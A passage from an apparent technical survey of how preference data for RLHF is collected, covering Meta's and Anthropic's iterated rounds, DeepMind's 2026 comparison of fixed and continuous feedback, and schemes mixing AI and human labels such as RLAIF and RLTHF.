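The third version was also worse than its predecessors at writing poems that rhyme. Until then, Meta had trained each version only on the best answers from the version just before it. For later versions, Meta added the best answers from all earlier ones. Touvron and colleagues report that this fixed the problem, though they give no figures.

Each new version started again from the base model, so the third must have picked up the problem from its training examples rather than from an earlier version's parameters. If the second version rarely rhymed well, the reward model had few good rhymes to choose from, however highly it would have scored them. Fresh comparisons alone would not have fixed this. The training data also needed good rhymes, and earlier versions had already written some.

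Meta fixed another weakness without asking raters for more comparisons. Early versions stopped following standing instructions, such as a request to act as Napoleon, after a few turns of conversation. The researchers attached the instruction to every user message, collected the model's answers, and then deleted the instruction from all messages except the first before training on them. The model learned to behave as if the user kept repeating the request. Human testers found that the old model referred to its assigned persona or hobby correctly 10% of the time by the fourth turn and never by the sixth. The new model still did so 100% of the time on the twentieth turn. Machine-made examples were enough because Meta already knew the right interpretation and could state it as a rule.

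### Anthropic's iterated training

Anthropic had tried weekly updates more than a year before Llama 2. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, call their method "iterated online RLHF". Raters chatted with the best current model and chose the more helpful of two answers at each turn. The researchers mixed these comparisons with the older ones, trained new reward models and chat models, and gave the new chat models to the raters. Despite the word "online", this was also periodic RLHF, with updates about once a week for about five weeks.

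Training usually makes a model's answers more alike, which would leave raters with less to compare, so Anthropic had raters work with several versions of the model at once. The weekly rounds added 22,000 comparisons to 96,000 earlier ones about helpfulness. Of the earlier comparisons, 44,000 covered answers from the starting model. For the other 52,000, a reward model picked the best of several candidate answers, usually 16, before a rater saw them.

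Raters clearly preferred the models trained with the weekly data. Bai and colleagues note that fresh data may not have been the cause, because these models also had about 20% more training data and better training settings, including a reward model that could process twice as much text.

To control for both, the researchers trained two more models with the same settings and the same amount of data. One used the 44,000 comparisons from the starting model, and the other used about 15,000 from each of the three sources. Raters again clearly preferred the model trained on all three sources, so neither the amount of data nor the settings can explain the whole improvement.

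The experiment does not show that the weekly updates were necessary. Two thirds of the comparisons in the second dataset came from systems better than the starting model, but only half of those came from the weekly rounds. Comparisons of better or more varied answers might have been enough, even if Anthropic had collected them all at once. Bai and colleagues also suspect that their raters improved during the project, which would favor the newer data. Google DeepMind compared fixed and continuous feedback more directly in 2026.

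Anthropic's raters also seem to have faced harder choices over time, as Meta's did. The final reward model, trained on all three sources, predicted 74% of choices between the starting model's answers, 70% in the second group and 67% in the weekly data. But the weekly data was the smallest of the three sources, so the reward model may also have learned it less well.

### Llama 3's six rounds

Meta repeated the cycle for Llama 3, with six rounds of new human comparisons. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (Llama Team, 2024) describes an extra step in which some raters improved the answer they had chosen, either by editing it or by telling the model what to change. Meta then trained the reward model to rank the edited answer above the chosen one, and the chosen one above the rejected one. This helps when both original answers are flawed.

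The team trained the reward model on comparisons from all rounds, but trained the chat model by DPO mainly on the latest batches. This makes sense because DPO trains the chat model directly on the answers in the data, which is most useful when they resemble what the current model would write.

For both purposes, the team discarded pairs in which the rater had rated the chosen answer only slightly or marginally better. It also dropped Llama 2's margin, which no longer helped much as the data grew. Discarding close pairs makes the remaining data cleaner, but Meta still had to pay for the discarded judgments. As a model improves and more pairs become close calls, each usable comparison costs more.

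Models produced most of the example answers. For each rater's prompt, the latest chat model typically wrote 10 to 30 answers and the reward model selected one. The team also generated over 2.7 million synthetic examples for programming. The team thought intensive human annotation could in theory solve the same problems, but synthetic data was cheaper and did not depend on how well annotators could program. But training the largest model on its own code did not help and could make it worse, so the team added automatic checks that ran the code and reported errors.

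The composition of the two datasets shows where Meta spent its human judgments:

| Kind of task | Share of human comparisons | Share of example answers |
|---|---|---|
| General English | 82.0% | 52.7% |
| Code | 6.9% | 14.9% |
| Reasoning and tools | 5.9% | 21.2% |
| Multilingual | 5.2% | 3.0% |
| Exam-like questions and long documents | – | 8.3% |

Most human comparisons covered ordinary requests in English, where no program can check whether the model understood what the user wanted. Code and reasoning made up 36% of the example answers but only 13% of the comparisons. The split was not strict, since the team relied on people to teach the model to use tools such as a search engine, and used mostly synthetic data for long documents because raters find them tedious to read.

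### Human rounds in 2025 and 2026

*Command A* (2025), Cohere's technical report on a model for businesses, compares the model before and after a final "polishing" stage. Human raters compared both versions with OpenAI's GPT-4o, and the polished one did substantially better. The improvement reflects the whole stage, so we can't tell how much of it came from new human comparisons.

Nie and colleagues give a fuller account of Meta's character model, which went through 15 versions between January 2024 and April 2025. Meta had signals from millions of users, such as thumbs-up marks and whether a person kept chatting. But the researchers found these signals noisy even after heavy filtering, and used comparisons from trained raters as the main reward. They used two of the user signals, but only to help select example answers.

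They also tested whether fresh prompts matter. They trained two copies of the same model, one on prompts from conversations with the latest version and the other on prompts from conversations with earlier versions. Users randomly assigned to the first copy engaged with it 10.6% more than those assigned to the second. The experiment varied the prompts and not the comparisons, so it supports using fresh prompts, which is a different change from the one in the drift table.

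A model can also be engaging without doing what the user asked. In this project, engagement and instruction-following improved together, at least for a while. Raters marked answers that broke a character's instructions, and rewrote answers when both options broke them. The share of answers with such violations, as judged by a language model, fell from 26.6% in the second version to 5.8% in the eighth. On a broader set of tests, it fell less, from about 27% to 16% over all 15 versions.

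Engagement per active user fell by 2.9% with the twelfth version, even though the reward model scored its answers to users' prompts above the previous version's 70.7% of the time, far more than usual. The researchers concluded that they had over-optimized, despite having kept retraining the reward model on new comparisons. They now aim for a reward-model win rate of about 60% in each round and treat anything above 65% as a warning. The next three versions stayed below 65%, and engagement rose again.

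## Google DeepMind's 2026 experiment: fixed against continuous feedback

In *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) set out to measure how much renewing the comparisons helps on its own, which Anthropic's and Meta's results don't show. They trained one language model in four ways, from using a single fixed dataset to updating after every 64 comparisons. Their best method needed fewer than 20,000 comparisons to match what the fixed dataset achieved with 200,000. However, a larger model made all of these comparisons in place of human raters.

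### The setup

The experiment starts from a nine-billion-parameter Gemma model that has had supervised fine-tuning but not RLHF. The team took 202,000 different prompts from a collection that Google uses for such training, on subjects including writing, coding, reading comprehension and math. It used 200,000 for training, 1,000 for choosing settings and 1,000 for the final test.

For each training prompt, the simulated rater chooses between two answers. The rater is a reward model trained on real human feedback and built on Gemini 1.5 Pro, a much larger model than the nine-billion-parameter Gemma. It scores both answers and picks the winner at random, with probabilities given by the Bradley-Terry model, so the same pair could get a different winner on a second draw.

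In the final test, the trained model and the starting model both answer the 1,000 unseen prompts. For each prompt, the simulator gives the probability that it would prefer the trained model's answer, and the win rate is the average of these probabilities. Because the same simulator also supplies the training data, a higher win rate shows that the model has learned the simulator's preferences, which may differ from people's.

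### Four ways to collect the comparisons

| Algorithm | Pair that the simulator judges | When training happens |
|---|---|---|
| Offline RLHF | Two answers from the starting model | Once, after all the comparisons |
| Periodic RLHF | Two answers from the latest retrained model | From scratch, after every 25,600 comparisons |
| Online RLHF | Two random answers out of 16 from the current model | After every 64 comparisons |
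| Information-directed exploration | The most disputed pair out of 16 answers from the current model | After every 64 comparisons |

The offline algorithm is ordinary RLHF with a static dataset, and the periodic one resembles what Meta did for Llama 2. After each period, the team trains a new reward model and a new policy on all the data collected so far. Shorter periods work better but require more retraining, which soon takes a lot of compute. Each period lasted 25,600 comparisons, which allowed about eight periods. During the first, the periodic algorithm was identical to the offline one.

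Online RLHF avoids the retraining by slightly adjusting the existing reward model and policy after each batch. The reward model learns from the 64 new comparisons. The policy then trains on the pairs the simulator judged and, for each prompt, on the answers with the highest and lowest rewards among the 16. It also trains on 64 further prompts for which only the reward model scores the answers. The policy therefore generates 32 answers for each comparison, and this extra computation is part of the reason the method needs fewer judgments.

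### The affirmative nudge

Earlier online methods tended to improve for a while and then collapse. Asghari and colleagues could delay the collapse with a lower learning rate, or go back to a version saved before it, but both remedies cost performance. What worked was a small change to the training signal. When answer A competes with answer B, training pushes the log-probability of A up or down in proportion to

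$$p(A \succ B) - \tfrac{1}{2} + \varepsilon,$$

where $p$ is the reward model's estimate that A would win, and $\varepsilon$ is a small positive number that the team calls an *affirmative nudge*. Each pair goes through training in both orders, so both answers get a push.

In the letter example, $p$ is 0.73 for the proofread version. Without the nudge, the proofread version gets a push of +0.23 and the explanation gets −0.23. With a nudge of 0.05 (the paper doesn't give the real value), these become +0.28 and −0.18. The model still learns which answer is better, but the preferred answer now affects it more than the rejected one.

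Asghari and colleagues don't explain why the nudge prevents the collapse. One plausible reason is that pushing down an answer's probability doesn't determine where that probability goes, and some of it may go to text worse than either answer. Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, saw something similar when they trained on fixed pairs. Even the preferred answers became less likely, though the drop was smaller than for the rejected ones. The nudge works against this by making the total push on each pair positive.

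The KL penalty is different too, because its reference model is a moving average of the policy's recent versions rather than a fixed model. This discourages sudden changes but lets the policy change a lot over thousands of updates.

### Finding the pair in dispute

Information-directed exploration also chooses which pair of responses to ask about, so the reward model needs to estimate how uncertain its predictions are. The team attached 100 pairs of small networks to the reward model, increasing its parameters by less than 5% in total. One network in each pair has random weights that never change, and the other trains on the comparisons. Each pair of networks contributes to a separate estimate of the reward, so the reward model can make 100 different predictions about which response would win a comparison.

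When there is plenty of relevant data, the trained networks learn to compensate for the random ones and the 100 predictions converge, but they still differ on unfamiliar answers. The algorithm checks all 120 pairs among the 16 answers and sends the simulator the pair whose predicted probabilities vary most.

This differs from choosing the pair whose predicted result is closest to even. Suppose all 100 estimates give the proofread letter a 50% chance of beating the explanation. Their variance is zero, so the algorithm won't request a comparison. If half the estimates are 90% and half are 10%, the average is still 50%, but the variance is 0.16. One half must be badly wrong about what raters want, and a comparison will help to show which.

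Dwaracherla, Asghari and colleagues (2024) had already used this kind of uncertainty estimate to choose comparisons in *Efficient Exploration for LLMs*, and needed far fewer of them. They trained only the reward model and kept the language model fixed.

The 2026 paper illustrates the selection with a prompt that asks whether a comment is negative or positive, and asks for no reasons. The comment is that about 20% of our water intake comes from foods such as lettuce and cucumbers. The least informative pair among the 16 answers was "Positive." and "Positive sentiment." The model can learn at most something about wording from a choice between them. The most informative pair was "positive" and "Neutral." The user offered only two options, and the comment doesn't clearly fit either. A choice between these answers shows whether the model should take the request literally and pick an option, or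 say that neither applies.

The team calls its examples simple and extreme, and the selection rule does not specifically favor pairs that differ in interpretation. In another example, about an article on gold hoarding in the 1930s, both answers in the most informative pair give the same reason for a government order. One adds background in a bulleted list and the other quotes the article, so the rater would be choosing between styles of explanation. The team also picked these pairs before training the reward model on any comparisons. The 100 predictions then differ only because of their random weights, so the examples mostly show that the rule starts by picking answers that are unlike each other.

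### Tenfold measured, thousandfold projected

Information-directed exploration reached the same win rate with fewer than 20,000 comparisons that offline RLHF reached with 200,000. This measured gain of more than tenfold reflects the whole method, not just the exploration. The method also used the nudge, trained on the best and worst of 16 answers where the offline policy trained on random pairs, and had a reward model with extra layers, which the team reports did not help the other algorithms. The paper doesn't report how much each of these differences contributed to the gain.

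The abstract also contains a much larger number. It projects that a million comparisons with the new method would match a billion with offline RLHF, a gain of 1,000 times. To get this, the team fitted a curve to each method's win rate $w$ after $n$ comparisons,

$$w(n) = 1 - 0.5\left(\frac{n}{a}\right)^{-b},$$

and extended both curves. Here $b$ sets how quickly the remaining losses shrink. Setting the two curves equal shows that the offline data needed grows as $n^{\,b_{\text{new}}/b_{\text{off}}}$, where $n$ is the number of comparisons that the new method uses. To get from 200,000 offline comparisons at $n = 20{,}000$ to a billion at $n = 1{,}000{,}000$, the ratio of the two exponents has to be about 2.2. If it were 1.8, the projected gain would be about 230 times.

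The experiment had 200,000 training prompts, so the offline curve extends to 5,000 times the most data it could have been based on. The formula also assumes that every method would eventually win 100% of comparisons. If offline training levels off below that, it may never match the new method with any amount of data, and a ratio would be meaningless. The projection is best read as a sign that the gap was still widening at the end of the experiment.

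One of the paper's examples is a multiple-choice math problem about how far a man walked. The offline model set up the right equation, but made a mistake in the algebra and concluded that none of the options was correct. The model trained with the new method correctly answered 50 km. This is an improvement, but a program could have checked the answer without a rater. The paper reports one win rate for all kinds of prompts, so we can't tell how much of the gain came from requests where the difficulty is knowing what the user wants.

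### Fresh answers and fresh judgments

Tang and colleagues, also at Google DeepMind, had studied why online methods beat offline ones. They used "online" in a narrower sense, in which the policy trained on its own new answers but the preferences came from a model fitted to a fixed dataset. Their offline policy trained directly on the answers in that dataset. Both used the same loss, and an 11-billion-parameter model replaced the raters. On all four datasets, the online policy reached a higher peak win rate, and it generally did better at the same KL divergence from the starting model.

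Tang and colleagues found that the variety of the answers did not explain this. They saved all the pairs from an online run, shuffled them and trained an offline policy on them. On three of the four datasets, this was hardly better than ordinary offline training. Training on the same pairs in their original order reproduces the online run exactly, so it mattered when the policy was trained on each pair. Pairs of better answers, written by the finished online policy, barely improved the starting model either. It helped if at least one answer in each pair came from the starting model. A model that usually explains letters probably learns more when its own explanation loses a comparison than when both answers are well-proofread letters that it would hardly ever write.

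The 2026 offline baseline already has this advantage, because its policy trains on its own new answers. The tenfold gain should therefore be in addition to the gap that Tang and colleagues measured. They also found that their preference models became less accurate as the policy moved away from the original data, an error that fresh judgments could correct. Meta's reward models lost accuracy on new batches in much the same way.

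More training against a fixed reward model has limited value. In *Does RLHF Scale?*, Hou, Du and colleagues (2024) trained a policy on more than 200,000 prompts with a fixed reward model. The reward kept rising, but results on math and programming tests improved quickly at first and then hardly at all. *Exploring Data Scaling Trends and Effects in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) found that increasing the share of newly collected training data lowered performance, and attributed this to a shortage of good prompts.

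Asghari and colleagues read Hou and colleagues too broadly when they cite them as evidence that more preference data brings little improvement. The 200,000 prompts came without new preferences, and the reward model did improve when Hou and colleagues gave it more data, almost linearly with the number of different questions. That test used math problems with known answers, so it is weak evidence about human preferences, but it does suggest that the reward model is where more data helps.

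They also found that, with the same reward model, reinforcement learning improved a 9-billion-parameter policy by 4.4% on average but a 200-billion-parameter one by only 1.9%. The DeepMind experiment used only a 9-billion-parameter policy, so its tenfold gain may not carry over to the much larger models that companies sell.

### When a static dataset works better

A model's own answers are useful only if some of them are good. Sun, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice*, trained three models with DPO, either on a static set of answer pairs or on pairs that the model itself had just written. A preference model labeled both. The table shows each model's win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0, a set of open-ended requests, adjusted for answer length:

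| Model | Before training | One round on static pairs | One round on its own answers | Static pairs, then its own answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 8B Instruct | 24.6% | 27.7% | 34.0% | 40.6% |
| Zephyr 7B | 8.1% | 20.8% | 13.7% | 33.3% |
| Phi-2 2.7B | 5.8% | 6.0% | 4.2% | 4.9% |

Llama-3 gained three times as much from training on its own answers as from training on the static pairs. Zephyr gained less than half as much from its own answers as from the static pairs. Once Zephyr had trained on the static pairs, though, its own answers helped far more than another static round, which took it only to 23.8%. Phi-2 got worse when it trained on its own answers first.

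Sun and colleagues explain this with two stages of training. At first a model needs varied answers, including ones it would not write itself, and later it needs good answers close to its own. This fits the KL-penalized objective, under which reinforcement learning can hardly make an interpretation more likely if the model almost never produces it. The explanation also implies that it makes sense to buy a static dataset first for a weak model. The Gemma model in the DeepMind experiment had already gone through supervised fine-tuning, which may have put it in the second stage, where its own answers are worth judging.

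### How much the choice of pair matters

The evidence on actively selecting pairs is more mixed than the evidence on fresh answers. Oh, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Random Is Hard to Beat*, compared active selection with random pairs in online DPO, using models of up to 7 billion parameters and several automatic judges. Active selection improved the win rate little or not at all and made each cycle about 20 times slower. They suggest that a modern model's own answers are already informative enough for random pairs to work well.

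Oh and colleagues, however, first chose prompts on which the policy was uncertain, then the pairs with the largest difference in implied reward, where the likely winner is clearest. This is nearly the opposite of picking disputed pairs, so DeepMind's rule could still work where theirs failed. Their active selection did prevent the collapses that occurred in some runs of a small Gemma model trained on random pairs. With one of the judges, those collapses lowered the model's accuracy on standard benchmarks by about 10 points on average. The advantage of active selection was much smaller for the stronger models.

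They also found that some policies lost over 10 points of benchmark accuracy even though a weak judge preferred them to the starting model more than 90% of the time. DeepMind's simulator is far stronger than that judge, but DeepMind's paper reports no separate benchmark that could reveal such a loss.

In *Data-dependent Exploration for Online Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026) added a bonus for unfamiliar comparisons to online DPO. On general requests, ordinary online DPO raised the win rate from 78.1% after one round to 91.2% after three, and the bonus brought the final figure to 92.8%. The bonus helped more on AlpacaEval 2.0, which uses a different model as the judge, with 41.6% against 36.1% without it. Running more rounds still seems to matter more than choosing comparisons more carefully, although the later rounds also had more data.

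Some exploration rules can keep comparing the wrong answers. Li and Yan (2025) prove this in *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* for a simple case with three possible answers. In the letter example, suppose that the best reply is to ask the user what they want, and that the algorithm doesn't yet know how proofreading or explaining compares with asking. A rule that favors uncertain answers makes proofreading and explaining more likely, so it keeps comparing them with each other. These comparisons don't show whether asking would be better, and the problem can last for an exponentially long time. Comparing every answer with a fixed, poor one doesn't solve it, because the new answer nearly always wins. Li and Yan propose comparing answers from the current policy with answers from the previous version.

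DeepMind's rule measures uncertainty about the pair itself, so it is less likely to repeat a comparison whose outcome is already well known. But it can choose only from the 16 answers the policy has written. If none of them contains a question for the user, the comparison can't show that asking one would have been best.

The largest savings in comparisons come from simpler problems. Chouliaras and Chatzopoulos (2025), in *Maximizing the efficiency of human feedback in AI alignment*, simulated the ranking of 100 items with hidden values. Pairing the items that looked most evenly matched took fewer than 2,500 comparisons, while random pairing needed more than 17,500 to produce a better ranking. Each item in the simulation was compared many times, whereas an answer in RLHF often appears in only one comparison. Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, also report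 that new selection rules improved efficiency, in tests on both real preference datasets and synthetic data.

### What live raters would change

None of these studies tested online learning with people giving feedback as the model changed. Anthropic's 2022 comparison with equal amounts of data did use live raters, but it couldn't separate the effect of fresh answers from that of better ones. Outsiders can't easily run the missing test. Asghari and colleagues say they don't intend to give enough detail to reproduce their results, and Lambert notes that, as of 2026, no open model has been released with fully open human preference data and the methods used to collect it.

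The simulator makes random choices on close pairs, but this noise is exactly the kind that the Bradley-Terry formula assumes, with one stable set of preferences behind every choice. Human inconsistency fits that assumption less well. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, found that it is biased in particular directions. When they removed the most inconsistent annotators from the data, the majority verdict on whether something was harmful flipped for 18.6% of prompts.

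A rater's judgment may also shift during the work, as *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) argues, but a typical dataset records only the prompt, the answers and the choice. In online training, a tired rater's choices would affect the model within minutes, and so affect the answers that raters see next. A method that learns from a tenth as many comparisons also has fewer to average out such errors. The pairs on which 100 estimates disagree may well be hard for people to judge too, but the experiment can't show this because its simulated rater never gets tired or confused.

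Continuous feedback also takes longer to collect, because the policy can't write the next batch of answers until raters have judged the current one. Twenty thousand comparisons in batches of 64 make about 313 updates, which take 13 days at one batch an hour, day and night. That is practical for a developer with raters in several time zones, but a fixed dataset can be labeled by hundreds of people at once.

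Judging somewhat larger batches at a time may hurt performance only slightly. When Tang and colleagues shuffled the data from an online run only slightly, so that the policy trained on answers a little older or newer than its own, performance held steady for a while before falling sharply. The best interval for human raters probably lies between 64 comparisons and the weekly batches that Meta collected for Llama 2. Even a small gain from working in rounds can be worthwhile. In *RLTHF* (2025), spreading the human labels over several rounds did up to 4.2% better than collecting them all at once.

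## AI labels against human labels: Google's comparison and later mixed schemes

The simulated rater in the DeepMind experiment had learned its preferences from human comparisons. A developer can also skip human comparisons and prompt an ordinary language model to choose between two answers. Lee, Phatale and colleagues tested this option at Google in *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2024), first released in 2023. They trained two versions of a small model by the same procedure, one on people's comparisons and the other on a larger model's, and then asked people which version was better.

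### How a language model judges a pair

The judge was PaLM 2 Large, a Google model that had learned to follow instructions without reinforcement learning. Each prompt told it to act as an expert rater, gave it a text with two numbered answers, and ended where the verdict would go. The researchers took the probabilities the model gave to "1" and "2" as the next token and rescaled them to sum to one. Each label was therefore a number such as 0.7 rather than a choice of one answer, and they trained the reward model to match it.

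The AI judge's choices matched people's 78.0% of the time when the prompt gave detailed criteria and asked for a written comparison of the two summaries before choosing, against 76.1% with the plain prompt. Adding sample judgments to the prompt did not help with summaries, and adding eight lowered agreement to 69.8%.

Language models also tend to favor an answer because of its position. When Lee and colleagues swapped the order of the two summaries, PaLM 2 Large chose the same position both times in 18% of pairs, nearly always the first. The smallest PaLM 2 did so in 56% of pairs, nearly always the second. The researchers therefore had the model judge every pair in both orders and averaged the two results.

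Suppose the judge would give the proofread letter a 73% chance of being the better answer if position had no effect, but adds 0.6 to the score of whichever answer comes first. The letter then gets 83% in first place and 60% in second, and the average of 72% is close to the original 73%. Swapping the order doesn't correct other biases, such as a preference for long answers, because they affect the score in either position.

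### Three tasks, rated by people

The first task was to summarize Reddit posts, for which OpenAI had published 92,000 human comparisons. The other two were helpful dialogue and harmless dialogue, each with more than 40,000 comparisons from Anthropic's 2022 project. PaLM 2 Large relabeled the pairs that people had judged, so the two static training sets differed only in their labels. The reward models and policies all started from the smallest PaLM 2.

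Human evaluators then ranked the finished models' answers, with no ties allowed. For harmless dialogue, they marked each answer separately as harmful or harmless, because many pairs were equally safe.

| Task | What the evaluators' figure measures | Trained on AI labels | Trained on human labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries | Preferred to the supervised model | 71% | 73% |
| Helpful dialogue | Preferred to the supervised model | 63% | 64% |
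| Harmless dialogue | Answers marked harmless (supervised model: 64%) | 88% | 76% |

In direct comparisons, evaluators preferred the model trained on AI labels to the one trained on human labels 50% of the time for summaries and 52% for helpful dialogue, neither a significant difference. Both models wrote longer summaries than the supervised model. Correcting for length cut their win rates against it to 59% and 61%, but the gap between them stayed the same.

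The advantage in harmlessness was statistically significant but is harder to interpret. The measure does not account for helpfulness, so a model that refused every request would score 100%.

Reward models trained on AI labels predicted held-out human comparisons less accurately than those trained on human labels in all three tasks, by 5 points for summaries, 8 for helpfulness and 2 for harmlessness. Yet the policies trained with them were about as good or better. Among the AI labels, the plain prompt led to a more accurate reward model than the detailed one (77.9% against 74.2%), but people preferred the summaries from the detailed prompt 59% of the time. Small differences in a reward model's accuracy are evidently a poor predictor of how good the resulting policy will be.

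### Scoring answers during training

Lee and colleagues also tried a version without a reward model. During reinforcement learning, the judge reads each new answer and rates it from 1 to 10. The reward is the average of the ten possible ratings, weighted by the probability that the judge gives to each:

$$s(y \mid x) = \sum_{i=1}^{10} i\,P(i \mid y, x),$$

which the researchers then rescale to run from −1 to 1. If the judge puts 60% on a 7 and 40% on an 8, the answer scores 7.4 before rescaling.

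Direct scoring replaces a static dataset of AI labels with an AI judge's scores for the current policy's answers. To save compute, the researchers used the smallest PaLM 2 as the judge. People preferred the resulting summaries to the supervised model's 74% of the time, compared with 68% when the same judge labeled pairs to train a reward model. When people compared summaries from the two methods, they preferred those from direct scoring 60% of the time, or 56% after correcting for length. The experiment can't show whether the gain came from judging fresh answers or from avoiding the errors that a reward model adds when trained on the judge's labels.

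For helpful dialogue, the judge and the starting policy were the same model, and training still produced answers that people preferred 66% of the time. So the judge does not have to be stronger than the model it trains, at least when that model is weak.

Scoring every new answer this way is practical only with a machine, because a policy writes far more answers during training than raters could read.

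### What the parity shows

On these tasks, a developer could have replaced the human labels with a model's without evaluators noticing any loss. But the tasks leave little doubt about what the user wants, since every summarization prompt asks for the same thing and the researchers spelled out the criteria for the judge. The study therefore provides little evidence about requests like "Can you look at this?", where the hard part is working out what the user wants done.

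The judge was also probably further from human level than it appears. Lee and colleagues compare its 78% agreement with human raters on summaries to the 73–77% agreement between human raters. But they measured the 78% only on pairs where the human rater was highly confident, while the 73–77% covers the whole dataset. On helpful dialogue, where requests vary more, the judge's best agreement was 69.1%.

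Some summaries from the model trained on AI labels ended with "How do I get over this?", although the post had not asked that. This is an error of interpretation because it changes what the writer wanted to know. The model trained on human labels made other errors, such as inventing a writer's age. People compared 70 pairs of summaries on accuracy, coverage and coherence and found no significant difference, but a sample this small could easily miss one.

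The models are also old. AI judges have become much stronger since PaLM 2, and that favors AI labels, but the answers they compare have also improved and are harder to tell apart.

Adding AI labels to the human ones brought no gain. A summarizer trained on both beat the supervised model 71% of the time, while one trained on human labels alone beat it 74% of the time, and the difference was not significant. The AI labels seem to have covered the same comparisons people had judged, so they added second opinions but no new prompts or answers. Lee and colleagues suggest either training on AI labels first and then collecting human labels on the resulting model's answers, or using far more AI labels than human ones, since AI labels cost less than a tenth as much.

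### Noise and bias

A common rule of thumb is that human labels are noisy but have little bias, while AI labels have little noise but more bias. Noise is error that varies from label to label and so tends to cancel out, while bias is error in the same direction each time.

Suppose that a rater picks the answer most people would want 73% of the time, and that five raters judge the same pair independently. Their majority is right when at least three of them are:

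$$\sum_{k=3}^{5}\binom{5}{k}\,0.73^k\,0.27^{5-k} \approx 0.28 + 0.38 + 0.21 = 0.87.$$

An AI judge might be right about everything except pasted letters, which it always treats as requests for an explanation. Asked five times about a letter that needs proofreading, it gives the same wrong answer five times. If such letters are 5% of the prompts, the judge is right 95% of the time overall, which is better than the five raters. But the raters' majority is right on 87% of the letters, while the judge is right on none of them. Average agreement with people can therefore hide errors that a human correction would fix.

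The two kinds of error also affect the reward model differently. If everyone wants the proofread letter but raters choose the other one by mistake 27% of the time, the score gap settles at about 1.0 in favor of proofreading, which is the right direction but smaller than it should be. The AI judge's labels produce a gap in the wrong direction, and collecting more of them makes that wrong estimate more certain.

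Google's study includes a small test of whether averaging cancels a judge's errors. The researchers had PaLM 2 Large explain and decide 16 times for each pair, with some randomness in the explanations, and averaged the results. Agreement with people fell from 78.0% to between 72.8% and 76.2%, depending on the amount of randomness. Lee and colleagues suspect that agreement fell because randomness made the explanations worse. But 16 samples also did no better than 4, with differences of at most 0.4 points. If the errors had been independent, the extra samples should have removed more of them.

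The rule of thumb overrates human raters because it assumes their errors are independent, so the calculation for five raters is a best case. Raters who follow the same instructions or share a preference for long answers will make some of the same errors, and a majority vote will repeat them. OpenAI's raters may all have rewarded hedged answers for this reason.

### Predicting which pairs need a person

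If people and models make different errors, a developer can try to assign each pair of responses to whichever is likely to label it better. *Hybrid preferences* (Miranda, 2024) describes a method from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) that predicts which pairs benefit from a human label. The team first built MultiPref, a dataset of more than 10,000 comparisons, each labeled by both people and GPT-4. This let the researchers assemble many versions of the dataset, each using human labels for a different set of pairs, and train a reward model on each.

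They then fitted a regression that predicts a reward model's score on RewardBench, a standard test for reward models. Its inputs are counts, such as how many of the pairs sent to people had long prompts or very similar answers. The team could then estimate the score for a new mixture without training on it, so they simulated many mixtures and chose the one with the highest predicted score.

The reward model trained on the best mixture for MultiPref, which used human labels for about 37% of the pairs, scored higher on a benchmark than the one trained only on human labels. The team found similar patterns in three other datasets. The savings begin only with later datasets, because the regression needed both human and AI labels for MultiPref. A higher benchmark score may not carry over to the language model, since in Google's summarization work a more accurate reward model did not necessarily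 produce a better one.

Human labels helped most on moderately complex prompts, with complexity measured by the number of goals and constraints, and on prompts that raised moderate safety concerns. Miranda suggests that simple prompts don't need a human label, while the most complex ones may be as hard for people as for models.

This measure of complexity probably misses ambiguous requests. "Can you look at this?" has one goal and no constraints, so it would count as simple, even though a person might well read it differently from GPT-4.

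### Sending people the doubtful pairs

*RLTHF*, the Microsoft project whose human labels worked better in rounds, looks for errors in the AI labels themselves. It proceeds as follows:

1. GPT-4o labels every pair, using a description of the task, the user's principles and a few examples.
2. A reward model trains on these labels and then scores the same pairs. The researchers sort the pairs by how far the labeled winner outscores the labeled loser.
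3. At the top of the list, the reward model strongly agrees with GPT-4o, and those labels stay. At the very bottom, it strongly prefers the labeled loser, and the researchers flip the label without asking anyone. People label pairs just above those, where the reward model finds little difference or leans against the label.
4. The next reward model trains on the trusted AI labels and the human ones, and the cycle repeats. Each human label appears several times in the data so that the AI labels don't swamp it, and many of the remaining doubtful pairs are left out.

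The researchers tested this on Anthropic's dialogue data and the Reddit summaries, using the datasets' existing human labels instead of new raters. With human labels for 6% of the dialogue data, agreement with human choices on test pairs rose from GPT-4o's 74.7% to 89.6%. With 7% of the summaries, it rose from 78.8% to 88.0%. The scheme worked on a random quarter of each dataset, so human labels covered roughly a quarter of that sample. The final reward model then labeled the rest.

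The accuracy figures are much higher than those of Google's reward models, which correctly predicted 72–79% of human choices from the same sources when trained only on human labels. The percentages are probably not comparable between the studies, because the reward models differ and the test pairs may too.

The human labels were essential. Without them, accuracy on the dialogue data was 75.7% after five rounds of retraining, compared with 87.7% for the full method. Using human labels without the repetition and the removal of doubtful pairs gave only 75.8%. A few corrections evidently have little effect if the errors around them stay in the data.

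The researchers also trained language models by DPO on each set of labels. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from Anthropic, judged how often their answers beat those of the supervised model:

| Who labeled the pairs | Dialogue | Summaries |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 49.2% | 59.2% |
| GPT-4o, plus people on randomly chosen pairs | 52.5% | 59.8% |
| GPT-4o, plus people on doubtful pairs (RLTHF) | 58.1% | 62.3% |
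| People | 55.7% | 60.2% |

In the first row, GPT-4o's labels gave no improvement, which conflicts with Google's finding that PaLM 2's labels worked about as well as people's for dialogue. The training methods and evaluators differed, so there is no single explanation, but AI labels that match human labels in one setup won't necessarily match them in another. The last row may reflect noise in the human labels, since RLTHF removes many doubtful pairs and the all-human dataset keeps them.

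RLTHF is better at finding random labeling errors than systematic ones. It detects a wrong label when the label conflicts with what the reward model learned from the other pairs. If GPT-4o misreads every pasted letter in the same way, the reward model learns the misreading as a rule, its scores strongly match those labels, and RLTHF counts them as trusted. People check a sample of the trusted labels, but the sample is less than 0.1% of the data, or fewer than 100 checks for 100,000 pairs. A misreading that affects 2% of the trusted pairs would appear in about two of those checks, and the researchers would probably take it for ordinary disagreement.

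### Estimating the bias and subtracting it

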